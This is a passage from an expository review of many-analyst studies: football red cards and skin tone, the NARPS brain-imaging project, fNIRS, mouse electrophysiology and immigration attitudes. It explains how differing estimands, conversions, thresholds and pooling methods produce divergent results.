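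The spread of analysts' estimates can be useful even to someone who rejects their average. Simply Statistics' *The analyst is a random variable* (2023) argues that a study's stated uncertainty should include variation between analysts as well as sampling variation and hidden bias. Combining se = 0.15 with τ = 0.10 would raise a single team's reported standard error to 0.180. Holzmeister and colleagues calculate that a conservative reading of their review would roughly double the standard error of a typical study, but they think it is too early to recommend a fixed multiplier.

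Shared error is the hardest part to measure because comparing the teams' results does not reveal it. Teams that suspect it can report it in the questionnaire by Sarafoglou and colleagues, but measuring it requires data with a known answer. The ecologist Lizzie (2025), in *Let's analyze how we analyze*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, would rather see a many-analyst study on simulated data, where the organisers know the truth and can see which methods come closest to it. She expects some ecologists to object that they know too little about their systems to simulate them, and she thinks that lack of knowledge would be a problem in its own right.

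## Red cards in football: one question read in several ways

The teams in the football trial agreed on the wording of the question but not on what they were estimating. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, whether referees show red cards more often to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off and leaves his team one player short.

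### The data and the stages

A sports statistics company supplied records on 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and on the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows covers one player and one referee, and gives the number of matches they shared and the cards the player received from that referee. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players. The organisers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so an odds ratio in this study compares the darkest category with the lightest.

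The file had two weaknesses that mattered later. It gave each player's club and league only at the time the company collected the data, although some of the cards were years old, and it did not record minutes played. The organisers told the analysts that the data could reveal an association but not its cause.

Seventy-seven researchers signed up, 33 teams submitted a first analysis, and 29 finished. The teams worked separately at first, then rated and commented on one another's methods without seeing results. Each team received feedback from about five others on average and could revise its work before filing a final report. The teams saw one another's results only after filing, and then argued about them by email.

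During the argument, the leader of Team 10 found that some teams' non-significant results might depend on controlling for club and league. One co-author, D. Molden, considered these controls a clear mistake, because about 150 to 200 players per league move each year and the file recorded only their latest club. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used the controls to rerun their models without them, but let each team decide which version to keep. In a last round of review, analysts who knew a given technique checked the analyses that used it for seven specific statistical faults.

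### What the teams found

The lowest of the 29 odds ratios was 0.89 and the highest was 2.93, but 20 of them lay between 1.18 and 1.48. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant link between darker skin and more red cards, and the other nine found no significant link in either direction.

The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. All of them took account of the number of matches, and three teams controlled for nothing else. The only other variable that more than half included was the player's position. The median odds ratio differed somewhat by type of model. It was 1.21 for the six teams with linear models, 1.34 for the fifteen with logistic models and 1.36 for the six with Poisson models.

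Silberzahn and colleagues checked whether the analysts had found what they expected. Team leaders rated the likelihood of the effect four times during the project. Their ratings before they saw the data correlated only weakly with their final estimates (rank correlation 0.14), while their ratings after the analysis correlated more strongly (0.43). This looks more like analysts changing their minds in response to results than like bias, but with 29 teams the interval around the first figure runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate influence of prior beliefs remains possible.

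Expertise explained little of the variation in the teams' results. The nine teams with the most statistical training and teaching experience had a median odds ratio of 1.39, against 1.30 for the others, and their results were just as scattered. Peer ratings did not seem to matter either. The median was 1.31 for teams whose methods their peers had confidence in and 1.28 for the rest, and the number of faults that reviewers found had a correlation of only 0.06 with the odds ratio.

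However, such a correlation only tests whether poorly rated teams got higher or lower estimates than the others. Bad methods may push some results up and others down, which increases the scatter without producing a correlation. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, sorted the teams by their peers' confidence in them and compared the scatter within groups. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.01 in the top group and 0.51 in the bottom group.

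That contrast comes partly from a single team. The bottom group must include Team 27, whose interval reached up to 78.66, because no other team's result could have produced the scatter in upper limits that Kummerfeld and Jones report. Silberzahn and colleagues saw no difference between the groups because they used the median absolute deviation, which barely changes with one extreme value. The top rating was 5, which suggests that the ratings came from the last review, which used a five-point scale and took place when everyone already knew the results. Reviewers may then have marked a method down because its answer looked odd. The ratings are therefore good evidence that peers can recognise an extreme result, but weaker evidence that they can tell in advance which methods will produce one.

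### Where the extreme values came from

The second-highest odds ratio, 2.88, is mostly a product of conversion. Team 21 had used a Tobit regression, a model for outcomes that pile up at a limit such as zero, and reported a coefficient of 0.28. The organisers wanted every result as an odds ratio, so they treated such coefficients as correlations, r, and applied two standard formulas:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²), and odds ratio = exp(πd / √3)

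Treating the Tobit coefficient of 0.28 as a correlation gives a d of 0.58 and an odds ratio of 2.88. But a Tobit coefficient is a slope, not a correlation, so the result is not comparable with the others.

The same formulas probably understated Team 10's result. They converted its coefficient of 0.01 to an odds ratio of 1.03, which looks like almost no effect. The first formula assumes two groups of equal size, but only about one player-referee pair in 80 involved a red card. With an event that rare, the median team's odds ratio of 1.31 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.009, which the formulas also convert to 1.03. Team 10 may therefore have found much the same association as the median team.

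The highest estimate, 2.93, came from Team 27's Poisson regression. Its interval, from 0.11 to 78.66, is compatible with dark-skinned players getting a ninth as many red cards as light-skinned players or nearly 80 times as many. Team 13 also used a Poisson model, but accounted for the same players and referees appearing in many rows. It got 1.41 with an interval from 1.13 to 1.75, so the data could support a far more precise estimate than Team 27's.

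Team 12 reported the lowest odds ratio, 0.89, from a model that treats some player-referee pairs as unable to produce a red card and gives each referee a separate effect. Its interval, from 0.49 to 1.60, includes the median estimate. Leaving out Teams 21 and 27 reduces the standard deviation of the odds ratios from 0.45 to 0.18.

### Four readings of the question

Morris's first condition for a useful alternative analysis is that it targets the same estimand, and he thinks the referee study fails this condition. He relies on a 2021 reanalysis by the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who found at least four interpretations of the question in the teams' reports.

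| Reading | Estimand | What to adjust for |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The difference in the risk of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players as they are | Only the number of matches |
| Discrimination | The difference that remains between players who are alike in everything else that properly affects red cards | Position, build, age and the like, but nothing that a red card itself changes |
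| Explaining red cards | The coefficient of skin tone in whichever model accounts best for red cards | Whatever improves the fit |
| Exploration | No fixed quantity, since the aim is to turn up something new | Anything |

Players' positions are one reason the first two readings can give different answers. Centre backs and defensive midfielders received a red card in 0.56% of their matches, against 0.25% for attacking and right midfielders. About 15% of the players in the two defensive positions had dark skin, against 6% in the other two. A descriptive estimate should include the extra red cards that come with playing in a defensive position, while an estimate of discrimination should remove them. Controlling for goals, by contrast, can bias an estimate of discrimination, because a player who has been sent off cannot score for the rest of the match, so goals are partly a consequence of the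 card.

Kummerfeld and Jones found the same disagreement in the teams' published emails. One analyst assumed the question was whether darker-skinned players get more red cards "solely because they have darker skin and not because of something else". Another team used no control variables because, for a descriptive statement, "it does not matter why a player ends up getting more red cards". Both had understood the instructions, but they were estimating different things.

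Kummerfeld and Jones describe three pitfalls that they think explain much of the variation in many-analyst studies. The organisers' question may be too vague to act on. The analysts may never turn it into an exact question about the variables in the data, or may not notice that they have chosen one exact question among several. And the team may lack knowledge of the subject, the data or the method. They contrast these studies with a project by van Dongen and colleagues, in which teams with different statistical philosophies reached similar conclusions about two medical questions. That project had clear questions, but it also had simple data and very experienced analysts, so it is unclear which of these led to the similar conclusions.

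### How much the readings explain

Auspurg and Brüderl could not sort all 29 teams by reading, because most reports never stated one. They instead fixed the discrimination reading and ran a multiverse analysis. They split the file into 371,813 records, one for each player in each match, and fitted logistic regressions with every combination of these options:

- age, height and weight, each left out, entered as a straight line or entered as a curve
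- position left out, in 5 categories or in 12
- club, country or neither
- the player's share of victories, in or out

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models. Their median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the crowd's 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06. Every estimate was above 1. The estimates formed two clusters, around 1.2 and 1.3, mainly because controlling for club, one of the two variables the teams had argued about, lowered the odds ratio by about 0.12.

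The reanalysis is convincing evidence that careful analysts with a fixed estimand would have agreed closely on this dataset, but weaker evidence that the different readings caused the original spread. Some of the 486 models had no control variables, as the descriptive question requires, and their estimates fell within the same narrow range. All 486 used the same type of model and the same prepared data, and none of the results needed converting. Among the ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl could confidently assign to the discrimination reading, the standard deviation was 0.10, against 0.18 for all teams except the two outliers. The readings may account for some of that difference, but the largest part of the original 0.45 came from two results that were badly converted or extremely imprecise. Auspurg and Brüderl would attribute some such results to the exploratory reading, since a few teams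 chose unusual methods on purpose. They also concede that a multiverse leaves out the coding errors and differences in data preparation that real teams introduce.

Fixing the estimand did not produce agreement on statistical significance, either. About 68% of the 486 estimates were significant, almost the same as the 69% of teams that found a significant effect. The odds ratios were close together, but many were near the significance threshold.

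Agreement on an estimate of discrimination does not make it correct. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to make a typical estimate (an odds ratio of 1.29, p = 0.019) non-significant. A factor correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards would be enough, and minutes played or a player's usual rate of fouling might qualify. They conclude that discrimination probably does not explain the link between skin tone and red cards. The calculation alone does not support that conclusion, because an estimate with p = 0.019 becomes non-significant if it shrinks by only about a sixth. They also point out that darker-skinned players in the same data received slightly fewer yellow cards (an odds ratio of about 0.94), even though referees have more discretion over yellow cards than over red ones.

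### What the organisers could answer

Silberzahn and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They deliberately asked about one outcome and one characteristic, rather than asking whether referees are biased against minorities and letting each team pick its own measures. In a follow-up project on gender, status and intellectual debate, more than 40 analysts did choose their own measures, and some found significant effects in opposite directions for the same hypothesis. The football question was more specific, but the comparison also supports the critics, because the looser question produced a wider spread of results.

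Another answer is that turning a plain-language question into a statistical one is part of an analyst's job. A reader of a single published paper depends on how its authors did this, and rarely sees how others would have done it. Auspurg and Brüderl partly accept this, since published articles are often vague about their estimands too. But they reply that an ordinary article would at least make clear whether its aim was descriptive or causal, and that reviewers would have stopped some of the stranger analyses.

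Morris reports a defence from Sabine Hoffmann, who helped organise a workshop where he spoke, though he is not sure how firmly she holds it. She suggested judging variation among all the results that would lead to the same headline. Her argument was that a newspaper would print "skin tone affects red cards" whichever of several estimands was used, so readers have an interest in how much those estimands differ. Morris was not persuaded, and thinks it dishonest to present a difference in estimands as a difference in analysis.

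The organisers' wording weakens their case. They had told the teams that the data could not reveal causes, but Silberzahn and Uhlmann described the results in terms of discrimination when they wrote in *Nature* that a single published analysis could have concluded anything "from no race bias in referee decisions to a huge bias". The analysts ended up more cautious. After the discussion, 78% agreed that there was a positive link whose mechanism was unknown, and on average the analysts slightly disagreed that referee bias was the likely cause.

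### What the pooled estimate answers

Bartoš and colleagues pooled the 29 results with single-dataset meta-analysis, which counts the shared data once, and got an odds ratio of 1.24, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.39. Standard meta-analysis gave 1.27, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.35 that is too narrow. They estimated the between-analyst spread as 0.13 on the logarithmic scale, so teams typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.14.

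The 1.24 depends heavily on four teams that reported extremely narrow intervals:

| Team | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.20 to 1.21 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 1.70 to 1.72 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 |
| 15 | 1.02 | 1.00 to 1.03 |

Teams 4, 7 and 15 did not account for the same players and referees appearing in many rows, and Team 10's interval went through the conversion described above. When the single-dataset method enlarges the standard errors, tiny ones stay tiny but ordinary ones become very large, so nearly all the weight goes to the teams that claimed the most precision. Recalculating the pooled estimate from the published intervals gives 1.24 again, with about three quarters of the weight on these four teams. Without them, the same method gives about 1.28, with an interval from roughly 1.04 to 1.58. The direction of the result stays the same, but the evidence is considerably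 weaker than the published interval suggests.

Teams may also estimate different quantities, and better weights would not solve that problem. The average then mixes those quantities in proportions that depend on who volunteered and how precise their results were. Suppose that dark-skinned players had 1.3 times the odds of a red card, entirely because of the positions they play in. The correct odds ratio would be 1.3 as a description and 1 as a measure of discrimination. If the crowd split evenly between these two readings, averaging on the logarithmic scale would give about 1.14. That would be wrong on both readings, and it would change if more analysts who favoured one of them joined.

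Mixing the readings does little damage in the football data because they happen to give similar numbers. Teams 5 and 8, which used no control variables, got 1.38 and 1.39, and the ten teams that were clearly estimating discrimination had a median of 1.33. Any mixture of these is close to 1.3. But nobody could have known that in advance, and it took a reanalysis with a fixed estimand to show it.

The pooled figure is therefore a reasonable summary of what similar analysts would report if asked the organisers' question. The descriptive comparison is enough to tell whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, with little need for many analysts. Finding out whether referees discriminate requires data on minutes played and fouls committed, which none of the 29 teams had.

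## Brain scans: pooling verdicts or pooling maps

The football teams each reported a number, but brain researchers usually end with a yes or no for each hypothesis and discard most of what they calculated to reach it. An organiser can therefore pool many teams' verdicts, as in a vote, or pool the calculations behind them.

### From scan to verdict

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby brain cells. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal from each every second or two while a person does a task. Analysts first correct the recordings for head movement, fit every brain to a common template, and usually smooth the images by blending each voxel with its neighbours, which reduces noise but blurs detail.

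They then analyse one voxel at a time. Suppose the task offers gambles with prizes of different sizes. For each participant, they fit a line relating the voxel's signal to the size of the prize and keep its slope. The voxel's z-value is the average slope across participants divided by its standard error. Where the brain does not respond to prize size, z-values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The z-values of all the voxels together form a statistical map.

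A map has more than 100,000 values. With the usual 5% threshold, 100,000 voxels without any response would produce about 5,000 false alarms, so analysts apply a stricter cutoff and blank out every voxel below it. They then answer yes if any surviving voxel lies in the region named in the hypothesis.

The cutoff can turn a tiny difference into a complete one. If it is 3.1 and two teams find peaks of 3.0 and 3.2 in the same place, one reports activity and the other reports none. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) show a conventional picture of an experiment's results, with one active patch on the right side of the brain. When they faded the weaker results instead of deleting them, a similar but weaker response appeared on the left. The cutoff also hides differences that matter. The paper presents four very different maps, one probably an artefact, that become the same picture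 once an analyst applies the cutoff.

### Seventy teams and nine hypotheses

The best-known many-analyst study in neuroscience is the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS). For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. For half of the participants, the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains, and for the other half, gains and losses covered the same range. Earlier papers using these two designs had disagreed about whether the brain registers a possible loss through reduced activity in areas that respond to gains or through areas linked to negative emotion, such as the amygdala.

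The organisers gave the teams up to 100 days to analyse the data as they would in their own laboratories and to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses. Each team also handed in its maps from before and after applying the statistical cutoff. Members signed an agreement not to discuss their results. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research, and no two used the same workflow.

The hypotheses concerned the amygdala, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low on the inner side of the frontal lobes) and the ventral striatum (deep in the brain). Earlier studies had linked the last two to gains. The table also includes two sets of forecasts and the result of pooling the maps, which are discussed below.

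| Hypothesis | Possible losses | Teams answering yes | Outsiders' forecast | Team members' forecast | Active voxels in region, pooled map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefrontal activity rises with gains | Half-size | 37% | 73% | 81% | 0 of 3,402 |
| 2. Prefrontal activity rises with gains | Same range | 21% | 73% | 75% | 7 of 3,402 |
| 3. Striatal activity rises with gains | Half-size | 23% | 88% | 74% | 0 of 173 |
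| 4. Striatal activity rises with gains | Same range | 33% | 88% | 79% | 7 of 173 |
| 5. Prefrontal activity falls with losses | Half-size | 84% | 69% | 95% | 2,101 of 3,402 |
| 6. Prefrontal activity falls with losses | Same range | 33% | 69% | 81% | 39 of 3,402 |
| 7. Amygdala activity rises with losses | Half-size | 6% | 56% | 7% | 0 of 672 |
| 8. Amygdala activity rises with losses | Same range | 6% | 58% | 27% | 0 of 672 |
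| 9. Amygdala response to losses is larger in the same-range group | Both | 6% | 48% | 19% | 0 of 672 |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where 50% would be an even split. Only hypothesis 5 had a large majority in favour. Only the three amygdala hypotheses came close to a unanimous no, and even there four teams answered yes. A researcher determined to report an effect could have found one for any of the nine hypotheses by using a real laboratory's workflow.

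The teams had no reason to prefer a positive result, since the organisers offered co-authorship whatever the answer. They also expected their results to be similar to other teams' results. When asked to rate that similarity from 1 to 10, they gave a median answer of 7 or 8 for every hypothesis.

### What went with a yes

The clearest difference between teams that answered yes and teams that answered no was that the yes teams tended to have smoother maps, probably because blending neighbouring voxels makes a broad, weak response easier to detect. Smoothness ranged from 2.5 to 21 millimetres on the usual measure, and the teams had not chosen most of this variation deliberately. The amount of smoothing a team reported applying did not predict its answers, and other steps, such as how it modelled head movement, also changed how smooth the final map was.

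Software and the method of correcting for the number of voxels also seemed to matter. Teams using the FSL package had nearly seven times the odds of a yes compared with teams using SPM, its main rival. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues repeatedly resampled the teams, only smoothness held up consistently. All of these factors explained far less of the variation than the hypothesis itself did. About half of the teams started from the organisers' cleaned version of the scans, which made no detectable difference.

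### Similar maps, different verdicts

The teams' maps from before the cutoff were much more alike than their yes-or-no answers. For each hypothesis, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues correlated the maps of 64 teams with one another and found one large group of similar maps. Average correlations within these groups ranged from 0.44 to 0.85. For hypothesis 1, the group contained 50 of the 64 maps, with an average correlation of 0.67, but only 38% of those 50 teams answered yes.

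After the cutoff, little of this similarity remained. Two teams' maps typically matched on 93% to 99% of voxels, but only because most voxels were blank in both. Among voxels that at least one of the two teams marked as active, the median overlap was between 0% and 6%. For every hypothesis, some teams had no active voxels and others had tens of thousands.

The teams chose different cutoffs and drew the regions differently. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, for instance, has no agreed anatomical boundary. But even when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one rule and one set of regions to all the maps, the disagreement remained about as large. The verdicts also depended on which rule they applied. For hypothesis 2, 39% of maps had activity in the region under one common cutoff and 77% under another, although only 21% of teams had reported any.

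Correlated maps can lead to different verdicts even under the same rule because correlation ignores overall scale. If one team's z-values are all 1.3 times another's, their maps correlate perfectly, but a peak of 2.8 in one map is 3.6 in the other, so only the second passes a cutoff of 3.1. The high correlations therefore show that teams agreed about where the response was relatively strong, but are weaker evidence that they agreed about how strong it was.

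Sundermann and Mathys (2024) tried a different yes-or-no test, which checks for an excess of low p-values across a whole region and does not require any single voxel to pass a cutoff. It detected weak or rare effects in regions where the original analyses had been negative or ambiguous, and reduced the disagreement for some of the hypotheses but not all.

Some of the disagreement also came from mistakes. For hypotheses 1 and 3, which share a map, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of everyone else's. Four of them used models that failed to separate the effect of a larger gain from the effect of doing the task at all. The areas that respond more to larger gains tend to become less active during a task, so mixing up the two effects flips the map. Two other teams included several overlapping predictors, which changed the meaning of the one for gains. The organisers had no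 modelling details for the seventh. Like some of the football teams, these teams estimated a different quantity, but they did so unintentionally.

### What researchers expected

Before publishing any results, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran two prediction markets. Each trader received tokens worth $50 to bet on the share of teams that had answered yes to each hypothesis. One market had 65 researchers from outside the project and the other had 83 members of the analysis teams, who knew their own team's results but nobody else's.

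Both crowds were far too optimistic. The average share of yes answers was 28%, but the outsiders' prices implied 69% and the team members' prices implied 60%. Only one of the 18 forecasts, the team members' 7% for hypothesis 7, fell within the margin of error of the true share. Still, the team members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly. Their forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the outcomes, compared with 0.55 for the outsiders.

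The team members who traded came from teams that had reported about as many positive results as the rest, so an unusual sample does not explain their optimism. Most of them bet in line with their own team's result, but those who bet against it placed larger bets. Each market covered only nine hypotheses, so the comparison between the two crowds is rough, but the overestimate is too large and consistent to be due to chance. A market is a way of pooling opinions, and here pooling did not remove an error that most traders shared. Prices even moved away from the true values over the ten days of trading.

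### Pooling the maps

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also pooled the 64 maps from before the cutoff, using a method that accounted for every team having used the same scans. The pooled map showed significant activity somewhere in the brain for every hypothesis except the ninth. For hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, there was activity in the region the hypothesis named. They concluded that inconsistent results from individual teams can yield a consistent result when combined.

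The evidence for this is strong for hypothesis 5, where 62% of the region was active, but weak for some of the others. The positive results for hypotheses 2 and 4 each depend on seven voxels, less than the volume of a 4-millimetre cube. The typical team's map was smooth over nearly 10 millimetres, so seven voxels are only part of one blurred spot. Hypothesis 1 got more yes votes than hypothesis 2 but had no active voxels in the pooled map, perhaps partly because the seven reversed maps entered the average with the wrong sign.

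A second method pooled only the locations of activity that had survived each team's cutoff. For hypothesis 1, it found 1,184 active voxels in the region where the pooled map had none. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues explain that a subset of teams can drive such a result, whereas the pooled map reflects the average of all teams.

Pooling the maps keeps information that a vote loses, but the organiser still has to apply a cutoff at the end, and a hypothesis near the cutoff can fall on either side of it. No one knows the right answers either, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend testing workflows on simulated data.

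### The variance of correlated maps

Pooling maps made from the same scans requires its own statistical methods. In *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025) developed several methods and tested them on the NARPS maps. They pooled z-values because different software packages report effects in incompatible units.

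At a voxel with no real response, the z-value in each of K maps has a variance of 1. The variance of the average of these K z-values is the sum of all the entries in the maps' correlation table, divided by K². Of the table's K² entries, K are ones, because each map correlates perfectly with itself, and the other K(K − 1) are correlations between different maps.

If 20 maps come from separate experiments, only the ones count and the variance is 20/400 = 0.05. If every pair of maps correlates at 0.8, the variance is

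(20 + 380 × 0.8)/400 = 0.81

Stouffer's method, the usual way of combining z-values, divides their average by the standard deviation it would have if the maps were independent. With 20 maps that is √0.05, or 0.22, so the method treats any average beyond 1.96 × 0.22 = 0.44 as significant at the 5% level. But the averages actually have a standard deviation of √0.81, or 0.9, so about 63% of them lie beyond 0.44, and the method would mark most of an inactive brain as active. It would turn an average z-value of 2 into 8.9, whereas dividing by the correct 0.9 gives 2.2.

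Lefort-Besnard and colleagues confirmed the problem on simulated maps that contained no activity. When the maps were correlated, Stouffer's method produced far too many false positives, while all five of their corrected methods stayed close to the intended rate of 5%. The corrected methods also stayed close to that rate when three of the maps were independent of the rest. These simulations did not test the methods' ability to detect real activity.

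Single-dataset meta-analysis, the method of Bartoš and colleagues, assumes that the teams' data overlap completely. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues can estimate the overlap because each team supplies a whole map rather than one number. But two maps also correlate because both pick up the same real activity, which makes the correlation of their errors look higher than it is and the test somewhat too cautious. The methods also assume that the correlations are the same throughout the brain. In the NARPS data they differed noticeably in some regions, such as the occipital lobe and the cerebellum, but allowing for this changed the equally weighted result only moderately.

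### Why the best weights failed

The simplest corrected method gives every map the same weight. Generalised least squares does better in theory, because it chooses the weights that minimise the variance of the average. It gives less weight to maps that repeat one another. If ten of 20 teams had run the same workflow on different computers, their maps would be nearly identical, and their combined weight should be little more than that of one map.

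On the first NARPS hypothesis, with maps from 55 teams, the three methods with equal weights marked between 9% and 14% of the brain as active, at a 5% threshold without correction for the number of voxels. The two methods with optimal weights marked 48% and 60%. Much of that activity came from the reversed maps and ran in the opposite direction to the majority's.

Suppose, for example, that 17 of 20 maps agree and three are reversed. Maps correlate at 0.8 within each group and at −0.4 between the groups. Errors that run in opposite directions cancel in an average, so balancing the two groups minimises the variance. The formula therefore gives the three reversed maps 49% of the total weight, compared with 15% under equal weighting, and each of them counts more than five times as much as a majority map.

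At a voxel where the 17 maps average 0 and the three reversed maps average 3, the optimally weighted average is 1.47 and its calculated standard deviation is 0.47. The combined z-value is therefore 3.1, and the voxel counts as active because of three maps out of 20. With equal weights, the average is 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the z-value is 0.6.

Lefort-Besnard and colleagues also point out that calculating the weights requires inverting the correlation table, and when the table contains distinct groups, small changes in it can alter the inverse drastically. They compared the NARPS maps with 24 maps that a single laboratory had made from scans of 1,080 people moving their right hand. The laboratory varied the software, the smoothing and two modelling choices, but the maps were all similar. For these maps, all five methods marked between 28% and 31% of the brain as active, and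 the optimal weights detected slightly more than the equal ones.

The optimal weights are optimal only if every map estimates the same thing. Hogarth's result that a crowd can gain from adding an expert who lowers its average correlation has the same limitation. The formula treats a map that is wrong in its own way as a valuable independent source. At least four of the seven reversed NARPS maps came from models that did not isolate the effect of gains, which the formula could not take into account. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default and optimal weights only for similar maps.

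### Brain imaging with light

A newer technique, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), shines light through the scalp and measures how much of it the blood absorbs. It is cheaper and more portable than fMRI and suits infants well, but it has fewer standard methods. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) had 38 teams analyse two datasets, and again no two teams used the same workflow. The same was true of the 168 teams that analysed one set of electrical brain recordings in the project described in Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *EEGManyPipelines*.

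In the first fNIRS dataset, people heard speech, noise or silence, and teams tested seven hypotheses about the group as a whole. At least 80% of teams agreed on five. Agreement was highest where earlier research gave a clear answer. For example, 81% found that speech activates the hearing area on the left side of the brain, and 80% rejected the claim that silence activates the visual area. But only 58% found that speech activates the left hearing area more than noise does, which earlier research also strongly supports. Most teams rejected the hypotheses with weaker support, even though the organisers expected them to be true.

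In the second dataset, ten participants tapped their fingers, and teams gave a separate verdict for each one. Yücel and colleagues grouped the participants by the quality of their recordings. For the hypothesis that two seconds of tapping with the left hand activates the movement area on the opposite side of the brain, an average of 52% of teams gave the expected answer for participants with clear signals, compared with 31% for those with noisy signals. Two similar hypotheses showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and a fourth, less certain one showed none. These figures measure how often teams gave the expected answer, not how much they agreed with one another, so an average of 52% may mean that the teams were evenly split.

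Teams that were confident in their analysis skills, who tended to have worked with fNIRS for longer, also gave more similar answers about the group-level hypotheses than less confident teams. Among the confident teams, 90% found the response to speech, compared with 60% of the less confident teams. Confident teams did not agree more about individual participants. Experienced researchers may agree more because they make fewer mistakes, but they also know better what result to expect, and both datasets had already appeared in published papers. Yücel and colleagues accept that this may have anchored some teams.

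They also looked for analysis choices that could explain why the teams' results differed. The main candidates were how teams handled poor-quality channels, how they modeled the blood response, and whether they tested single channels or whole regions. None of these effects was significant after correction for the number of tests, so they are possible explanations that need further study.

### Agreement that hid a disagreement

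Electrophysiologists record the electrical activity of brain cells directly, and many of them consider their data clearer than brain images. In March 2026, a group of them tested that view by giving 18 teams identical recordings from three unnamed brain areas in 18 mice. The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers* is the organisers' own account, ahead of a planned journal paper.

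One question was which area had the most sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast rhythmic activity best known from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Twelve of the 17 teams that answered found no difference between the areas. But some of the twelve had detected almost no ripples anywhere, while others had detected up to ten a minute in each area. Some teams counted any burst that exceeded a set strength, others also required a slower wave at the same moment, and still others judged partly by eye.

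In NARPS, analysts reached different verdicts even though many of their maps agreed. Analysts in the mouse study reached the same verdicts, but their measurements differed. A vote would have been misleading in both studies, but pooling the measurements would not have helped in the mouse study, because averaging zero and ten ripples a minute gives five, a rate that may not fit any analyst's definition of a ripple.

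The organisers deliberately left the questions vague, as researchers meet them in practice. Teams split almost evenly over two other questions, about how closely the activity of different cells or areas is linked, and CON²PHYS's *Pilot studies* describes similarly little consensus at an earlier event with about 80 participants. Only a question about decoding, in which teams predict something from brain activity and score how often the prediction is right, produced much agreement. The organisers attribute this to accuracy being a single well-defined number, which most methods approach by different routes. The teams had nothing to gain from any particular answer, so their disagreement shows how much the definitions leave open to interpretation. A full version of the project, with 15 questions and a deadline of 30 November 2026, should show whether the pattern holds beyond these events.

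## Immigration and social policy: wide disagreement on limited data

Social scientists have long disagreed about whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test the idea on the same survey data. A laboratory can scan more people to get firmer evidence, but researchers who compare countries have only so many countries to study, which limits what they can learn however many analysts take part.

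### The task and the results

The teams had 161 members, most of them sociologists or political scientists. They received answers from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people whether the government should be responsible for things like pensions, health care and jobs. The data covered six of these questions, 31 countries and up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016. The organisers added yearly figures for each country on immigrants as a share of the population (the stock) and the net change in that share (the flow).

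Every team began by reproducing a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, who had used two of the survey years and found no general effect. Results varied somewhat even at this step. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) found that teams with the original code matched the original sign and significance for 95.7% of results, while teams with only a written description of the method did so for 89.3%.

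Each team then designed its own best test of the hypothesis, filed a plan and ran it. After checking the survey questions, one team decided it could not test the hypothesis reliably, and another team's models failed to produce estimates. The other 71 teams submitted 1,253 models with numerical results. Most submitted at least 12 because they paired each of the six questions with each of the two immigration measures. One team submitted 124. With every team weighted equally, a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant.

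The teams also had to draw a conclusion in words. Sixteen drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, bringing the total to 89. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 said it could not be tested with these data. (The paper reports the 23 as 28.5%, but 23 of 89 is 25.8%.) "Reject" generally covered inconclusive results as well as evidence against an effect, so the 54 rejections do not all mean that immigration makes no difference.

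### What "unexplained" means

Breznau and colleagues coded 166 features for every model, expecting to find out which choices drove the results. The features included the measures, the countries, the type of model, and the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs. No two models were identical. The researchers dropped 59 features that appeared in only one or two teams' work, and used regressions to test which of the other 107 were associated with higher or lower estimates. The research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the analysts' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. After the researchers also accounted for a small experiment within the project, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained. They attribute this unexplained variance to a "hidden universe" of minute decisions that researchers often do not notice they are making.

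That inference needs care, because anyone who runs the same code on the same data gets the same estimate, so the analysts' choices, including their mistakes, account for all of the variance. The 95.2% is the share of that variance that a short list of coded features does not predict. Choices the organisers did not notice are one possible reason, but there are others.

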